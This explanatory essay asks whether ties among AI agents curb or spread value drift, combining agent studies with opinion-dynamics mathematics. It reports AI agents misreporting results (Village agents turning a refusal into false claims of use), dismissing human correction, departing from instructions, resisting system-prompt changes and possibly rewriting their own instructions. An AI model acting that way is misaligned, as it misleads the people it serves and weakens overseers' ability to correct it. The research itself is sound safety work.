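# Does mutual dependence among AI agents hold their values steady or spread drift?

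## What value drift is and how agents come to depend on one another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, often for hours with little supervision. Operators increasingly run agents in groups, where each agent reads the others' messages and builds on their work. Over a long run, an agent's priorities can move away from the ones its developers or users gave it. Researchers call this value drift, or goal drift when the priority is a goal for a specific job. In a group, other agents might correct an agent that has begun to drift, or they might pick up the drift from it.

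The AI Village is a group of this kind. The AI Digest, which studies what AI systems can do, started it in April 2025 with four agents. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* reports that each agent has its own computer and internet connection, that all of them write in a group chat, and that the organisers usually set a new goal every week, such as running an event or competing in a chess tournament. After every 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to add what it wants to remember to the end of a memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent shortens it. The file carries over from one goal to the next indefinitely. Binksmith counted more than 15 agents. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* later counted 27, working eight hours a day.

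Kozobarich reports that during a project on global poverty, these agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent back a polite, probably automated refusal. The agents treated the reply as proof that their tool was useful, wrote that into memory and repeated it in later messages. By the end they were telling prospects that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. No operator asked for this. An outside observer would find it hard to tell whether the agents now gave honesty less weight in their decisions, which would be value drift, or had simply come to believe something false, which would not.

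### What counts as drift

Value drift is a lasting shift in an agent's priorities away from its starting or intended values, without anyone having chosen it. If an agent stops recommending a drug after reading that it is unsafe, it has changed its opinion of the drug but may care about patients exactly as before.

Experiments do not always separate values from opinions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models about moral dilemmas and unsafe requests, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked the same questions again. GPT-5's stated positions shifted by 54.7%. Some of this shift is closer to a change in values than in opinion, since a model's answer to a dangerous request depends on how heavily it weighs harm. But the models still had the whole debate in their context when they answered the second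 time, so the result doesn't show whether the change would outlast the conversation.

A change of role can also look like drift. Language models can play many characters, and training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, recorded the models' internal activity, and found a direction in it that separates the assistant from the rest. They then tracked the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when the talk was about coding or writing, but moved well away from it during therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI. Most of this looks like a change of role, because the user's latest message predicted a model's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but barely predicted the change from its previous position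 (R² of 0.10). A model that takes on a mystic's voice under one line of questioning will probably return to the assistant role when somebody asks for a checklist. The change can still do harm while it lasts. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

An agent also cannot lose values it never had, so *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) separates instantiation (expressing the assigned values at the start) from retention (keeping them later). More than half of the simulated people in the study failed at instantiation.

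The "starting" and "intended" values in the definition can conflict, so any claim about drift should specify which it is measured against. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and twelve tasks, and planted comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule told GPT-5 mini to favour speed over re-checking login tokens, and the comments argued for security, the agent was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. Under the opposite rule, with comments arguing for speed, it showed no such slide. The agent had departed from its instructions in favour of a value it apparently already held from training, so it drifted relative to its instructions but not relative to its training.

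The review *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that telling drift from adaptation in practice remains an open problem. In its examples, an agent that reorders its priorities after new intelligence has adapted, while one that optimises for a misreading of its commander's intent has drifted.

### How an agent changes with and without retraining

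A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while an agent works, but its context changes. The context is the text the model reads before each output, made up of the agent's instructions, incoming messages, and a record of its earlier actions. The same weights produce different behaviour when the context differs, so an agent can drift without any change to its weights.

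Ordinary reading can shift some of a model's answers. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, Grok 4's answers to political questions shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side, although nobody was trying to persuade it. On conservative topics, the shifts generally grew as the reading lengthened from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

Stored memory lets a change last beyond the conversation that caused it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift: repeated summarising can distort what an agent knows, and biases that build up in its notes can pull its behaviour away from its original instructions. Kozobarich observed that summaries in the Village tend to keep conclusions and lose the doubts that came with them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, explains that safety rules are also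 vulnerable, because a procedure that keeps whatever helps the current task can drop a rule that has not yet come up.

Memory can also carry a preference into tasks where it is irrelevant. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored traits such as thrift or impatience in agents' memories, then gave the agents professional tasks where those traits had no bearing. The agents chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories, and all eight models showed the effect.

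*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* gives the most direct demonstration that notes can pass a change in attitude from one agent to another. In 3,680 sessions, agents summarised a technical document, and half of them had adequate work rejected five or six times without explanation. In a survey afterwards, those agents expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system they worked in. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a note for a future copy of themselves. Copies that read notes from agents whose work had been repeatedly rejected also showed the shift, even though their own work was easy. The shifts in the main experiment were small, around 2 to 5% of the survey's scale, and the agents' answers may differ from what they would do.

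Edited instructions are a third route. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents run a simulated investment fund for profit, then rewrote their standing instructions (the system prompt) to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, so for some agents the record of past behaviour outweighs the current instructions. An operator's deliberate edit is not drift, but some coding tools load part of the system prompt from a file in the project folder, and an agent with permission to write there could change its own instructions or another agent's.

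Retraining alters the model's weights and so reaches every agent that runs on the model, whereas a bad note starts with one agent. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training, the stage that gives a model its assistant character, ties the model to that character only loosely. An operator may also replace the model under an agent and keep everything else. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes measuring the effect of such a swap by comparing the agent before and after, with its written identity and tasks held fixed.

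### How much a single agent drifts

The investment simulation comes from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to measure goal drift. The system prompt gives the agent one goal, say low emissions, while news items and emails from stakeholders push it toward the other, profit. None of the messages directly orders the agent to change its goal. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. When told simply to maximise profit, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 on a drift scale from 0 to 1, and a more emphatic instruction cut those scores sharply.

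Menon and colleagues repeated the test on newer models with a slightly different score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget

An agent that puts 80% of its budget into fitting stocks and 20% into opposing ones scores 0.2. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero, apart from minor fluctuations.

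That steadiness was fragile. The researchers took a 30-step record in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had the newer models continue from it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had stayed steady on their own, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Reasoning models resisted better, though only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across versions of the experiment. In a second simulation, of an emergency room, the effect depended heavily on the setting.

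An earlier finding by Arike and colleagues may explain this inheritance. When they replaced part of an agent's history with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell. When they kept the history but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of examples. Drift seems to depend less on the context's length than on the pattern of behaviour in it, which the model tends to continue. Most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence suggestive.

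An agent that stays stable for thirty steps may not stay stable for a month. *The Horizon Gap* reports results from Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made money in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear link to the context filling up. They are a loss of coherence more than a change of values, but they suggest that long-run failures can be rare and abrupt, so an average over a few short runs would miss them.

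If a 2025 model working alone barely drifts from its goal, its peers can do little to reduce that drift but could increase it substantially.

### Three ties between agents

Agents in a group can depend on each other through influence, which requires only that one agent sees what another produces. *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board* (Moon, 2026) describes a case from July 2026. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured how strong this influence is. They showed an agent five answers from other agents, some of them pushed towards one extreme of a value, and scored the agent's own answer from 0 to 10. On average across 56 values, a one-point rise in the peers' score was associated with a rise of 0.32 points in the score of Llama 3.3 70B's answers and 0.61 points in Gemma 3 27B's. These numbers measure coupling, which is how strongly one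 agent's next state depends on the states of others.

An agent is materially dependent on others when it needs them to succeed. One Village agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, cannot process images, so it sometimes asks other agents to do tasks that require looking at a screen. It would need their help even if their messages never changed its views.

The third tie is mutual regard, which means that agents give weight to each other's welfare or goals when making decisions. An agent would show regard if it spent working time rescuing a colleague's project with nothing to gain for its own task. This is the hardest tie to infer from behaviour, because an agent that expects a favour in return would act the same way.

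The three often occur together, and "social entanglement" is a convenient descriptive label for agents being bound by any of them. The term does not appear to have an established technical meaning in research on AI agents. *Spacetime-Entangled Networks (I) Relativity and Observability of Stepwise Consensus* (2018), a paper on computer networks, has the closest usage. It calls two agents entangled when they jointly make a promise that neither could make alone, which is close to material dependence but has nothing to do with values.

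### When a tie counts as a brake

A tie between agents is a brake on drift if the connected agents end a run with values closer, on average, to the intended ones than the same agents would if they ran alone. Both runs must use the same models, tasks, pressures and running time.

Agreement within a group does not show that its values have held steady. Suppose the intended value is 0 on some scale, and ten agents working alone end up scattered between −2 and 2, at an average distance of 1 from it. The same ten in a shared chat all finish at 3. They agree perfectly, but they are on average three times as far from the intended value. This comparison averages each agent's distance from 0 because the average of the lone agents' positions could be close to 0, which would hide their drift. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*,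 found in simulations that conformity can drive individually well-aligned agents into a stable misaligned state.

Agreement can even make an error harder to correct. Village agents once spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated, and when humans told them it did not exist, they took the correction as gaslighting. In a later history of the Village, which Kozobarich quotes, an agent praised the group because it "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

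The comparison also has to account for chance. Agents vary from run to run even when nothing has changed, so *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds that variation. Actions need to be measured as well as words. In the debates that Geng and colleagues staged, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated positions shifted far less than GPT-5's (24.9% against 54.7%), but the two models' behaviour shifted by almost the same amount, about 40%.

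Few experiments test whether agents do better together or apart. Liu and colleagues compare a group that contains a disturbed agent with the same group undisturbed, which shows how far a disturbance spreads but not whether the members would have done better apart. Experiments with inherited records come closer, since they compare an agent's behaviour when it continues its own history with its behaviour when it continues another agent's. Arike and colleagues swapped records in both directions between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. Claude had never actively bought the wrong stocks when continuing its own records, but it did so when continuing GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less on Claude's records than on its own. The swap therefore made one agent worse and the other better, although most of the individual differences were too small to be statistically significant.

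## Averaging with others: which drift it cancels and which it leaves

Averaging is the simplest rule that moves agents towards each other, and any such rule can produce the two-way effect of Arike and colleagues' record swap. Researchers have studied averaging since the 1950s, mostly as a model of how people's opinions change when they talk. The models treat an opinion as a number, and a value can be treated the same way, for instance as the weight an agent gives to honesty, measured so that 0 is the intended weight. Only experiments can settle whether language-model agents average, but the mathematics shows which drift averaging could remove if they did.

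### Repeated averaging

The social psychologist French proposed an early version in 1956, and DeGroot generalised it in 1974 as a way for experts to pool their probability estimates. In the DeGroot model, each agent repeatedly replaces its position with a weighted average of its own position and those of others:

x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is agent i's position after t rounds, and w_ij is the weight agent i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If W is the matrix of weights, the rule is x(t+1) = Wx(t). The coupling is stronger when agents give more weight to each other and less to themselves.

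Agents that follow this rule usually end up agreeing. Berger proved the exact condition for agreement, which *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) restates in terms of powers of W. At some round, at least one agent's starting position must contribute to every agent's current position. Two groups that don't influence each other fail this condition, and each settles on its own answer. Two agents that each fully adopt the other's position also fail it, because they swap positions forever.

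Agreement can also fail if agents stop listening to each other too quickly. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) gives an example with two agents, the first of which never moves. The second ends up agreeing completely if it gives the first a weight of 1/t in round t, but it stops halfway if the weight shrinks as 1/t². An AI agent might behave like this if its own growing record crowds out its peers' messages, and its peers would then influence it mostly in the early rounds.

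The group's final position depends on who listens to whom. It is a weighted average of the starting positions, and an agent's weight in it is its influence. For three agents in a line, each averaging equally over itself and its immediate neighbours, *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) calculates that the middle agent has 3/7 of the influence and the other two have 2/7 each. If the middle agent starts at 1 and the others at 0, all three finish at about 0.43.

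An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so if agents only average their positions, the highest position in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* that some groups of language-model agents leave their starting range, so something besides averaging must be moving them.

### Averaging with an anchor

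In the DeGroot model, agents forget where they started. Friedkin and Johnsen added an anchor, a pull that returns an agent towards its starting position whatever its peers do:

x(t+1) = (1 − θ)Wx(t) + θx(0)

The number θ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between agents. At 0 the agent simply averages, and at 1 it never moves. An agent following this rule picks the best compromise between agreeing with its neighbours and staying close to its starting position.

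Anchored agents move closer together, but they reach agreement only if all the agents with anchors agreed to begin with. In an example that Hegselmann and Krause take from Friedkin and Johnsen, four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The third never moves, and the others have anchors between 0.2 and 0.3. They finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. With the same weights and no anchors, all four would finish at 75.

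The anchored rule also keeps everyone within the starting range, since it only adds the starting positions to the average. A group whose members all start at the intended value will therefore stay there under either model. Averaging can spread drift through a group, but something else has to cause it.

### Adding drift at every step

An elementary illustration is to add two kinds of drift to the anchored rule:

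x(t+1) = (1 − θ)Wx(t) + θx(0) + μ + noise

The push μ is shared drift because it moves every agent by the same amount in the same direction at each step. The noise is independent drift, which differs from agent to agent and averages zero. We assume that every agent has the same anchor and starts at the intended value, 0. We also assume that W averages evenly, meaning that the weights all agents place on any one agent, including its own weight on itself, add up to 1.

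Now take the mean of both sides. Even averaging leaves the group's mean, m, where it was, because each agent's position goes into the next round with a total weight of 1. This leaves

m(t+1) = (1 − θ)m(t) + μ + (mean of the agents' noise)

W has dropped out, so the group's mean moves in the same way whoever talks to whom, and even if nobody talks at all.

Suppose there are 100 agents with no anchor and no push, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. After 100 steps, an agent working alone has strayed by about 1.0 (0.1 × √100). The group's mean has strayed by only about 0.1, because averaging over 100 independent agents divides the noise by √100.

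The mean of 100 agents that never communicated would also have strayed by 0.1, because their errors cancel when averaged. Communication changes how far each agent is from that mean. If every agent averages over all 100 at every step, it differs from the mean only by its latest bit of noise, and it strays about 0.14 from the intended value. The typical agent is then seven times closer to that value than it would have been alone, so averaging substantially reduces independent drift. It works less well in a sparser network. If the 100 agents form a ring and each averages only with its two neighbours, an agent strays by about 0.27.

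Averaging slows the drift without stopping it. Xiao, Boyd and Kim (2006), in *Distributed Average Consensus with Least-Mean-Square Deviation*, showed that with symmetric weights and noise at every step, the mean wanders at random and its variance keeps growing, while the differences between agents stay bounded. After 10,000 steps, the mean of the 100 agents will have strayed by 1.0, as far as a lone agent strays in 100 steps. The bound on the differences between agents can be loose in a large network. Jadbabaie and Olshevsky (2015), in *Scaling laws for consensus protocols subject to noise*, note that on a ring it grows in proportion to the number of agents.

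The noise also has to be independent. If the correlation between any two agents' noise is ρ, the variance of the average noise is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of one agent's noise. At a correlation of 0.5, the mean of the 100 agents strays by about 0.71 instead of 0.1. They cancel noise about as well as two independent agents would, and adding a million more would barely help. Agents that run on the same model and read the same files will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the number of agents in a group says little about how well they can correct each other.

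Averaging does not reduce the shared push. A push of 0.01 per step moves every agent by 1.0 in 100 steps, whether or not the agents are connected. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, analysed nearly the same equation, without an anchor, for people who pool evidence before choosing between two options. They found that in any connected network, every member's expected position is the push multiplied by the time. In their model the push is the evidence for the right answer. Averaging removes the noise around it, so the error rate falls exponentially as the group grows. When the push is drift, the same process makes the group more reliably wrong.

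Averaging with others has a drawback that the mean distance from the intended value doesn't show. Suppose the agents are subject to both the push and independent noise. After 100 steps, about a quarter of lone agents are still within 0.5 of the intended value because their noise happened to offset the push, compared with practically none in the fully averaging group. The mean distance is a little smaller in the group (1.0 against 1.17), so averaging still reduces drift slightly, but it leaves almost no agents near the intended value to compare the others with.

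A push can also act on only some of the agents. If it acts on ten of the 100 and the agents work separately, those ten move by 1.0 and the other 90 don't move. If all 100 average equally, each moves by about 0.1. The average distance from the intended value is 0.1 either way, so averaging spreads the drift across the group without reducing the average. That is an improvement if small deviations are harmless and large ones are not. But if any agent past 0.05 will break a safety rule, averaging increases the number of rule-breakers from ten to 100.

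### What an anchor adds

With an anchor, the mean stops moving when the anchor's pull, θm, equals the shared push, μ, so the shift can never exceed μ/θ. If θ is 0.1 and μ is 0.01, the shift is at most 0.1. This limit doesn't depend on W, so it is the same for a lone agent with the same anchor.

Anchors also limit the noise. This table gives the drift after 100 steps, as a standard deviation for the noise and as a shift for the push:

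| Source of drift | Lone agent, no anchor | Mean of 100 agents, no anchor | Lone agent, anchor 0.1 | Mean of 100 agents, anchor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, 0.1 per step | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Noise correlated at 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Shared push, 0.01 per step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A modest anchor reduces a lone agent's drift from independent noise nearly as much as averaging with 99 peers does for an agent without an anchor (to 0.23 and 0.14, respectively). The anchor also works when the noise is correlated across agents or when all agents are pushed in the same direction, whereas averaging with peers mostly does not.

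Ties between agents do change how far a shared push moves them when only some have anchors. Suppose 50 of the 100 agents have an anchor of 0.1 and the rest have none. Working apart, the anchored agents stop drifting at 0.1, while the others reach 1.0 after 100 steps and keep going. If they all average together, the whole group settles at about 0.2, so the anchored agents drift twice as far as they would alone and the others drift much less. More generally, the stability condition in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* implies that a steady push has a limited effect if every agent either has an anchor or is influenced, directly or through others, by an agent that has one.

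### Hubs

So far every agent has had the same influence. In practice, one agent might plan the work for all the others, and they might read its messages far more closely than it reads theirs. If agent i has a share p_i of the total influence, independent noise of equal size moves the group's common position with a variance proportional to the sum of the squared shares. The group therefore averages noise like

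1 / (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_n²)

equal agents. For 100 agents with equal shares, this comes to 100. If one hub has half the influence and the other 99 share the rest, the sum of squares is about 0.253, and the group averages noise like about four equal agents. After 100 steps it has strayed by 0.5 instead of 0.1.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved a general version of this for people who each start with a noisy estimate of some true value. As the society grows, everyone's opinion converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero, so adding members doesn't help if they all defer to the same one.

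A hub can still be worth having if it is steady enough. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) shows that when errors are independent, each agent's best share of influence is inversely proportional to the variance of its errors. So in a group with 99 other agents, a hub should have half the influence if the standard deviation of its errors is about a tenth of theirs. If it is more than about a sixth of theirs, the group would do better with equal shares than with a hub that has half the influence.

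A hub's own drift is more dangerous than its noise. Suppose the push of 0.01 per step acts on the hub alone. If the agents work apart, the hub moves by 1.0 and the agents' average distance from the intended value is 0.01. If they average with the hub holding half the influence, the whole group moves by about 0.5. Averaging alone has multiplied the average drift by about 50.

### Committed agents

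A committed agent influences others but never changes its own position. In the DeGroot model, it gives all its weight to itself. If there is exactly one such agent and its influence reaches everybody, the whole group ends up at its position, however little weight the others give it.

The weight affects only how long this takes. Suppose 99 agents start at the intended value, 0, one committed agent stays at 1, and each of the 99 averages evenly over all 100. At every step, the 99 close one hundredth of the remaining gap. They are halfway to the committed agent after 69 steps and 95% of the way after about 300. A majority of 99 to one does not prevent the drift in this setting, because only the other members of the majority keep each agent near 0, and they are all drifting too.

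An anchor changes the outcome as well as the speed. If each of the 99 agents has an anchor of 0.1, they settle at about 0.08. Mathematically, an anchor is a private committed agent fixed at its owner's starting position, so the group settles between the starting positions and the position of the real committed agent.

Committed agents can therefore also protect a group. If ten of the 100 agents are fixed at the intended value and the rest average evenly over everyone, the ten act on the others like an anchor of 0.1 and cap the effect of the shared push at 0.1. A fixed source of information, such as a document that every agent reads and none can edit, enters the equations in the same way as an agent that never moves. Such a document could hold a group in place if it states the intended values, or slowly pull the group away from them if it contains a mistake.

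An agent may not have to stay committed for long to pull a group towards its position. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) models a series of discussions that each end in a vote, with the median position as the result. Five agents have equal influence and mild anchors. One starts at 1 and the other four at 0. If the anchors stay mild throughout, the group eventually agrees on 0.2, the plain average. In a second version, an agent that is too far from the result refuses to move in the next discussion, until the others have come close enough. The group then agrees on 5/7, or about 0.71. The lone dissenter still compromises, but it ends up much closer to its starting position than the majority does to theirs.

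### Agents that ignore distant positions

Ordinary averaging gives distant positions the same weight as nearby ones. In bounded confidence models, agents consider only positions close to their own. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) reports that two groups of researchers presented such models independently in 2000.

In the version by Deffuant and colleagues, two agents meet at random. In a simple form of it that Goethe University Frankfurt's *Opinion dynamics under bounded confidence* writes out, they move to the midpoint if their positions differ by less than a threshold, and otherwise neither moves. In the version by Hegselmann and Krause, everyone updates at once:

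x_i(t+1) = the average of x_j(t) over all agents j, including i itself, with |x_j(t) − x_i(t)| ≤ ε

Hegselmann and Krause started 625 agents at random positions between 0 and 1 and varied the threshold ε, which represents the agents' confidence. At 0.01, the agents ended up at 38 separate positions. At 0.15, they formed two camps, and at 0.25 they all agreed. The two camps form because agents at the extremes have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards and gather into clusters. These clusters draw in agents from the thinly populated areas between them until the gap is wider than ε.

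When an agent drifts further than ε from all the others, they can't correct it and it can't influence them. Suppose 99 agents are at 0 and one jumps to 1. With even averaging over the whole group, every agent is at 0.01 after the next step. With a threshold of ε = 0.25, the one agent stays at 1 and the rest stay at 0. The average distance from the intended value is the same in both cases, but with the threshold the drift is concentrated in a single agent, which an operator could find and restart.

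Agents with intermediate values can keep a drifted agent in contact with the rest. If agents ignore values more than 0.25 from their own, two agents at 0 and 0.4 never influence each other. Adding a third at 0.2 moves the outer two to 0.1 and 0.3, which are close enough for all three to agree on 0.2 in the next step. The drifted agent has then moved halfway back to the intended value of 0, but the agent that started at 0 has moved away from it.

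A split in the Hegselmann-Krause model is permanent without noise, but noise can undo it by moving the two sides back within range of each other. *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (2015) proves that if the noise never exceeds half the threshold, the agents will come within ε of each other in finite time, wherever they start. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019) adds that, for thresholds up to a third of the scale, the agents cannot stay together if the noise can exceed half the threshold in both directions. A drifted agent may therefore rejoin the group by chance, but the proof sets no limit on how long this takes, and nothing in the model draws the meeting point towards the intended value.

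Confidence can also be lopsided, with agents readier to accept positions on one side of their own than on the other. Suppose two agents start at 0 and 0.2, and each listens to anyone up to 0.25 above it but only 0.1 below. The lower agent moves up to 0.1 while the upper one ignores it. They are then close enough to listen to each other, and they agree on 0.15 instead of their starting average of 0.1. Hegselmann and Krause found the same effect with 625 agents. The final average moved in the favoured direction, and it moved furthest when agents had very little confidence in the other direction. A group of agents that accept slightly laxer standards more easily than slightly stricter ones would become laxer even without any push, though never laxer than its laxest member was at the start.

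## Do language-model agents behave like the averaging models?

Language-model agents that talk to each other usually converge, at about the speed the averaging models predict, but they often settle on a different position from the one those models predict. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this is mainly because the language model itself biases the agents towards a particular position, regardless of where they started.

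### Where groups settle

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested the DeGroot model directly. Groups of 20 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, exchanged messages for 80 rounds on topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Each agent started out for, against or neutral, with instructions to give 60% or 80% of the weight to its own previous opinion and split the rest equally among its neighbours. A separate language model scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

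The agents largely came to agree. In 315 runs, the standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083. The speed also matched the theory, which predicts that disagreement halves every

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds. Here λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, by size, of the weight matrix W. It is closer to 1 when the network is sparse or when agents give more weight to themselves. At 0.9, disagreement should halve every 6.6 rounds, and at 0.8 every 3.1. The measured times followed this curve closely. The instructions to average probably helped, because without numerical weights the final disagreement was twice as large (0.165).

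The DeGroot model failed to predict what the agents would agree on. Its forecasts of their final opinions had a typical error of 0.32 and fell in the right category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Runs with lopsided starting opinions showed that the model failed because the agents leaned toward one side of a topic. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began mostly against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the groups leaned in favour.

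### A pull towards the model's own position

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tried to identify what the averaging models leave out. They ran groups of 30 agents on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, had them argue about climate change, vaccines or gun control, and fitted several equations to the results. One of them adds a bias term to the anchored rule:

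x_i(t+1) = w_s x_i(t) + w_n (average of i's neighbours) + θ x_i(0) + φb

The weights w_s, w_n, θ and φ add up to 1. The term b is a single position between −1 and 1 that attracts every agent with strength φ. Another version gives more weight to neighbours with similar opinions, a gradual form of bounded confidence.

The bias term affected prediction error by far the most. On runs not used for fitting, it reduced the accumulated error in the group's predicted average by 81 to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56 to 66% for Qwen3. It also helped for Gemma 3, except on climate change, where it slightly increased the error. The preference for like-minded peers changed the error by a few percent at most, and had no measurable effect once the equation included the bias term. The anchor to the starting opinion added almost nothing, and its weight θ never exceeded 0.04, compared with 0.17 to 0.37 for φ.

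With Llama 3.1's fitted weights for gun control, the agents' starting opinion has little effect on where they settle. The equation predicts that they settle at about 0.69 if they all start at −0.5 and at about 0.81 if they all start at 0.5, so a starting difference of 1 shrinks to about 0.12.

Mathematically, b acts like a committed agent that everybody listens to, so peers offer little protection against it. In several cases, an equation with no influence between agents predicted the group's behaviour better than any of the other equations. The weight agents gave their neighbours ranged from 0.004 for Llama 3.1 on gun control to 0.17 for Qwen3 on vaccines.

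Part of the apparent pull may come from agents that never fully adopted their assigned opinion. Probine and colleagues take an agent's position from its instructions until it posts, so an agent that argued its assigned side weakly from the start would appear to have moved. Probine and colleagues also caution that b could reflect the prompts or the scoring method as well as the model's leanings.

### Why the anchored rule can still fit well

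*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the anchored rule, also known as the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In its experiments, groups of four to eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions over ten rounds. The questions tested either common sense or the choice of a software tool. The agents ran on six language models and reported a probability for each answer in every round. One agent in each group was told to keep defending a wrong answer.

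The anchored rule fitted the reported probabilities with an R² of 0.85 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Fitted to the first rounds only, it still predicted the last three with an R² of 0.77 to 0.97. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B were among the most predictable models, and a small Mistral model was the least predictable. The ordinary agents also moved towards the committed agent's answer, as the equations predict.

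These fits conflict with the other results less than they seem to. In the experiments with assigned opinions, an agent's starting position can be far from the model's preferred position. Abedini and colleagues let each ordinary agent answer the question alone first, so its starting position already reflected the model's own view. In that setup, an anchor to the starting position and a pull towards the model's view have nearly the same effect, so a good fit isn't evidence for one over the other.

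The measure of fit matters too. Abedini and colleagues calculated R² on the positions rather than on the changes in position, which can make a poor account of movement look good. Suppose half of the positions start at 0.1 and half at 0.9, and each then moves up or down by 0.1 at random. A forecast of no movement gets an R² of 0.94 on the positions and 0 on the changes. The anchored rule's R² would probably have been lower on the changes too, though this doesn't mean that the rule predicted no movement in their experiments.

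### Opinions outside the starting range

Pokharel and Dantu did calculate R² on the changes, and the anchored rule did much worse. They had three agents diagnose a patient from a list of symptoms. The agents were arranged in a ring, so each read one other agent's answer, and each revised its probabilities for 42 diseases over five rounds. The researchers ran each of ten cases three times on each of three models.

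In one Llama 3.1 70B group, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any of the three agents' starting values. Neither the DeGroot model nor the anchored rule allows this. The probability of the correct disease exceeded the range of the agents' starting values by more than 0.10 in 77% of Llama's runs, 23% of Qwen3-32B's and 27% of gpt-oss-20b's. It exceeded that range by more than 0.02 in about three quarters of runs for all three models, so the difference between them depends on the threshold.

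Pokharel and Dantu replaced the anchor to the starting position with a hidden one:

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + α(x_j(k) − x_i(k)) + φ_i(b_i − x_i(k))

Agent i moves part of the way towards its neighbour j and part of the way towards b_i, which the paper interprets as the agent's internal belief. b_i is calculated from how the agent's answers change, not observed. If φ_i is 0, the equation becomes the DeGroot model, and if b_i equals the starting position, it becomes the anchored rule. An agent can leave the starting range only if some agent's b_i lies outside it.

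The hidden anchor improved the fit to the data for all three models, as extra parameters almost always do. The better test is whether parameters from two runs of a case predict the changes in a third:

| Model | DeGroot | Anchor at start | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

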